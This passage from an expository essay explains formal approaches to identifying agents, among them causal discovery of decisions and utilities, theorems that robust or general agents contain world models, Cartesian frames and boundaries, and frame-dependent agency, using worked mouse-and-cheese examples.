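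Cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese usually is. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to a random square regardless of the direction it chooses, moving the cheese no longer changes the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. The arrow from Cheese's mechanism is therefore terminal. Direction is a decision, Cheese is a utility, and Position is a chance node that matters to the mouse only as a way to reach the cheese.

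The terminal arrow runs from a consequence back to the choice that produces it. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Garrabrant's idea that agents are a way for the future to influence the past. Here, the consequgences can influence the choice because the mouse learned about them in earlier trials. In a system without agents, such as the causal chain X → Y → Z, the procedure finds no arrows between mechanisms and returns an ordinary Bayesian network.

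### What the experiments assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent responds in the best way in every situation it could face.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches for no reason.
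- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its parents.

No real mouse meets the second condition, and no laboratory could fully meet the last. The procedure can still find a decision if some available change to the utility, or to something on the causal path to it, would alter the agent's behaviour, but it may then also report decisions that aren't there. The theorem also assumes that the system contains agents with utilities. It doesn't show that anything else the procedure picks out should be called an agent, which depends on whether one accepts the definition.

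The assumption about connected groups excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, they share one utility, and the procedure finds a single agent. It would also treat Ana and Ben as one agent if each cared only about their combined payoff.

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Red's decision affects only Blue's payoff, while Blue's decision affects both payoffs. Red can still gain by adopting a rule that changes what Blue does, as the leader did by committing to B in the game with the follower. The assumptions exclude choosing a rule for that reason, so the procedure labels Red's decision a chance node.

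Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If someone rewired its heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on in cold weather. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts.

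Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their direction from whatever created them. It does mean a mouse that could no longer learn would stop being an agent, although it would still run to the cheese.

### Arrows between mechanisms

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommendation system for predicted clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. The mechanisms also matter in this system. Suppose engineers trained the predictor on past users' clicks. If users began to react differently to political posts, the predictor would change, and the system would then change what it shows.

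By the standard used for the mouse, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary diagram is the same however the engineers built the predictor, because the extra arrow runs between mechanisms, which that diagram doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming arrows.

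Many methods for inferring causes from data call for similar caution, because they assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. That assumption is reasonable for the way temperature depends on altitude, which is the same in every country, but it fails for an agent's decision rule, which changes in response to other mechanisms.

### One thermometer, three labels

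The labels the procedure assigns can depend on which variables it is given. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three | decision | chance | utility |
| thermometer and reading | left out | decision | utility |
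| blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | left out |

When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the designer picks a blueprint in order to get correct readings. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism includes the designer's work. The designer would have made a different thermometer if temperature were measured on another scale, so the thermometer itself looks like the choice. If the model leaves out the readings, the designer seems to be aiming only for a certain kind of thermometer.

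These answers are compatible. In each model, one variable stands for a choice and another for the purpose of that choice, but the models differ in which variables these are.

A model's level of detail can also change how many agents it contains. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, since the critic adapts to make its predictions accurate and the actor adapts to follow them. Kenton and colleagues accept both this model and a coarser one with a single agent, which influences its surroundings to get reward.

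"Discovering Agents" rejects a third diagram, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is part of the environment. Applying a test for incentives to that diagram would falsely imply that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. So even if several descriptions of a system are correct, others can be wrong.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Kenton and colleagues use experiments to locate an agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start with a known agent and use its choices to find out how its environment works.

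The setup is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent then picks a policy without further practice. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility its policy achieves. The interventions are "local", which means that each one changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing or reversing its value. They also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random with known probabilities.

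Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, those policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of its utility. They prove this by mixing two environments in which the agent would choose differently and finding the mixture at which its choice changes.

Suppose the mouse is now on a dry floor, so it always reaches the square it chooses. A lamp and a cheese dispenser are wired together, but we don't know which controls the other. The mouse sees neither before it chooses. If someone turns the lamp on, the cheese comes out on the right with some probability r. In fact r = 0.8, but only the mouse knows this.

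With the lamp on, the mouse goes right. If we put the cheese on the left ourselves, it goes left. Now we mix the two, turning the lamp on with probability m and otherwise putting the cheese on the left. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.8m, so the mouse goes right when 0.8m is above 0.5, or when m is above 0.625. By trying different values of m and watching the mouse, we find the switch at 0.625 and calculate

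r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

We then force the lamp off. Suppose the mouse now goes left, so we mix this intervention with putting the cheese on the right. If the mouse switches at m = 0.714, the probability that the cheese comes out on the right with the lamp off is 1 − 0.5 / 0.714, or 0.3. Since this differs from 0.8, the lamp controls the dispenser. If the dispenser controlled the lamp, forcing the lamp on or off would make no difference to the cheese, and both experiments would give the same probability. (The lamp would then not be upstream of the mouse's utility, so its choices wouldn't tell us how the lamp responds to the dispenser.)

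If we know only that the mouse's regret is at most 0.1, we can recover r only approximately. The mouse may switch anywhere between m = 0.5625 and m = 0.6875, so r lies between 0.73 and 0.89. For small regrets, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and we may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

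### What the agent has to know

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the utility by way of other variables in the environment.
- The best policy isn't the same for every possible environment.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables there are.
- The variables include all common causes.

The icy-floor problem, as drawn, violates the first of these assumptions because Direction affects Cheese through Position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. One can also redraw the problem with "slips" as a chance node that Direction doesn't affect.

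The theorem covers "almost all" diagrams. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable might change how widely the payoffs vary but never their average, so the agent's choices would not reveal it.

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without first experimenting, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees. Correlations from her old ward won't be enough. By the theorem about Pearl's hierarchy, observations almost never determine what an intervention would do, so an agent that has only observed its environment can't adapt this well without further assumptions.

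Richens and Everitt's theorem is much stronger than an older result, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. They point out that the older theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. It doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although it is reputed to.

But the mouse has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that someone could calculate the model from its responses to every mixture of interventions, and could calculate the best responses from the model. It doesn't follow that part of the mouse's brain represents a lamp with an arrow to a dispenser. The condition is also very demanding, since it covers interventions on every variable and every mixture of them. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge,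 but not the whole graph.

### Changing the goal instead of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current one. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and do not change over time. Every state can be reached from every other.

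A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, an observer who knows the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

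The proof uses either-or goals, which the agent can achieve in two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For example, we might put the mouse back on the ice 100 times and let its first move be a bet on whether it will slip at most k times or more than k times. If it slips a quarter of the time and bets well, it will bet on "more than k" when k is below 25 and on "at most k" when k is 25 or higher. We therefore learn the probability of slipping from the k at which its bet changes, without observing any slips.

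With P = 0.25 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is 0.20 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.065 for goals of up to 101. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But it may know little about very rare events, because the error can be large relative to P when P is small.

An agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the very next step reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. In the lamp experiment, we could learn them from a single choice by the mouse because we could adjust the odds of the lottery as finely as we liked. When the environment is fixed, we need long goals to learn how much better one action is than another, because short goals show only which is better.

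The recovered model is also of a different kind, since it describes how the agent's own actions affect the state as a whole but does not include a causal graph of the variables within the state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state and to cases that involve randomness. It also requires less generality from the agent, since its proof uses only goals made up of two alternatives.

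In both theorems, the observer knows the agent's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues compare their result with the more familiar problem of inferring an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. Given any two of the goal, the model and the policy, we can infer something about the third, but we can infer much less from the policy alone.

### One table for a mouse and a ball

A Cartesian frame of the icy floor has two rows and four columns. The probabilities are in brackets.

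| | no slip, cheese right (0.675) | no slip, cheese left (0.075) | slip, cheese right (0.225) | slip, cheese left (0.025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **go right** | cheese | none | none | cheese |
| **go left** | none | cheese | cheese | none |

The same table describes a ball that can roll either way. It lists the result of each direction, but not which direction the mouse or the ball would take, or whether moving the cheese would change that. The theory of frames therefore can't detect agents, and isn't meant to. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Garrabrant's series, Rohin Shah describes the theory as a way to think about agency and tells readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

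Shah makes the point with a deliberately unnatural example, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt.

| | ice melts | ice stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **don't trap it** | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, but it controls nothing. If we describe the worlds in enough detail to include whether the sunlight was trapped, the atmosphere controls that. So its lack of control in the coarser description isn't a sign that it's not an agent.

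Many frames can fit the same set of worlds, as the team's frame and Ana's both fitted the vault. Shah considers the theory's ability to compare such ways of dividing agent from environment a strength.

### Boundaries around objects

People usually separate an agent from its environment by drawing a boundary around a body. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* contrasts this kind of boundary with a frame. Suppose the world consists of basic objects, each of which can be in various states. A boundary sorts the objects into those inside the agent and those outside. A frame instead expresses each possible state of the whole world as a combination of a state of the agent and a state of the environment.

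Every boundary gives a frame, because the objects inside have their own joint states and so do the objects outside. The converse is false. Take two cells that can each be black or white, so that the world has four states. There are three ways to describe those states by two independent yes-or-no features:

- the colour of cell 1 and the colour of cell 2
- the colour of cell 1 and whether the cells match
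- the colour of cell 2 and whether the cells match

Only the first comes from a boundary, because no cell records whether they match. The gap grows quickly as cells are added. Three cells have eight states and, if we ignore which side is the agent, three possible boundaries. But there are 840 ways to write the eight states as combinations of a two-valued feature and a four-valued one.

Garrabrant wants this extra freedom for things that have no fixed body, such as a gene, an idea that spreads from person to person, or an algorithm. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, one program runs on two machines. A boundary around either machine leaves out half of what the program determines, but a frame can treat what the program computes as the agent's choice. This freedom leaves many more frames to choose from, and Garrabrant no longer expects a single true factorization of the world to settle which one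 to use.

Real boundaries also have thickness. A cell's membrane affects both the inside and the outside of the cell. Garrabrant treats the membrane as part of both, so the inside and the outside are independent only once we know the membrane's state.

Andrew Critch, whose series on boundaries prompted the post, replied that he also wanted to use "boundary" for social boundaries, which are hard to describe as lines between particles. He suggested "partition" for dividing objects and "factorization" for dividing states. In either case, a boundary would be a third part between inside and outside. He also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant agreed about the wording but saw little benefit in a new name.

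A reader commenting on the post suggested a deeper difference, that Critch is looking for a condition a system must meet to contain an agent, while Garrabrant is looking for a language in which to discuss agents at all. These are separate tasks because a gas in thermal equilibrium, for example, should fail a test for agents, but a general language must still be able to describe it.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

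In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't determine whether a system is an agent without first choosing how to describe it. They use "frame" in a broader sense than Garrabrant does, closer to a reference frame in physics. They start from a 2009 definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

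- *An agent is separate from its surroundings.* A person feeling her way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- *It is the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But which parts of a causal model originate actions depends on the variables in it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- *It has goals.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour whatsoever.
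- *It adapts.* A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if every change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The last item explains the odd result about the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues require a system's rule to change when the effects of its actions change, so the thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent. It would qualify if any response to temperature counted as adaptation.

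Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems to go too far. Their argument shows that each condition can be applied in more than one way, but not that all the ways are equally good. For example, the actor and the critic had two acceptable descriptions and one that gave a false answer about incentives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard, that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, also gives a reason to prefer some descriptions. Abel and colleagues mention this standard as one possible principle for choosing a reference frame and leave the question open.

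They also say that they have no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof of their claim. In physics, a train's speed depends on who measures it, but a simple formula converts one observer's measurement into another's. Cartesian frames have some rules of this kind, since coarsening and the subagent relation connect different descriptions of one world. Nobody has yet worked out such rules for the four choices above.

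### Free choice in a determined world

Every frame with more than one row assumes, as Shah states openly, that choice is basic, in that the agent could pick any row whatever the environment is. Deterministic physics rules this out. If the state of the laboratory this morning fixes which way the mouse will go, a complete description of the laboratory allows only one outcome, so the frame has one row and one column and the mouse controls nothing.

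Some philosophers would reject determinism instead. Helen Steward defends *agency incompatibilism*, the view that nothing could be an agent in a fully determined world, and *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that she extends this to most, if not all, animals. On this view, a mouse that really chose between left and right would be evidence against determinism.

Shah's answer requires less. A frame describes agency "from the inside", as it appears to something that is still deciding. We shouldn't apply it directly to physical laws, but it is appropriate once we have decided to treat part of the world as able to choose. This avoids the conflict with determinism but doesn't tell us which options to list. The reason we give the mouse the rows "left" and "right" but not "fly to the cheese" has to come from outside the theory.

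Kenton and colleagues don't require free choice. In their model, the ice and the usual place of the cheese fully determine the mouse's rule, because the fixed order settles ties between equally good rules. The experimenter can find the decision only because other things determine it. In a Cartesian frame, by contrast, the agent's option doesn't depend on the environment.

The two approaches come into conflict if we put the usual place of the cheese in the columns.

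| | cheese usually right | cheese usually left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **go right** | finds it 70% of the time | finds it 30% of the time |
| **go left** | finds it 30% of the time | finds it 70% of the time |

Once the mouse has learned, the cases in the two 30% cells never occur. A physical description of what happens would omit them, but without them there would be no choice to describe. They also explain the mouse's choice, because it would find less cheese if it went the other way.

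We can make the rows independent of the columns again by making each option a way of learning, such as "go where the cheese usually is" or "always go right". The frame then has four rows, and the mouse observes where the cheese usually is, as the umbrella carrier observed the rain after looking outside. But the mouse's way of learning has causes too. If evolution would have produced a different one in a world where cheese behaved differently, then by Kenton and colleagues' definition the agent includes the process that produced the mouse, as it did with the thermostat.
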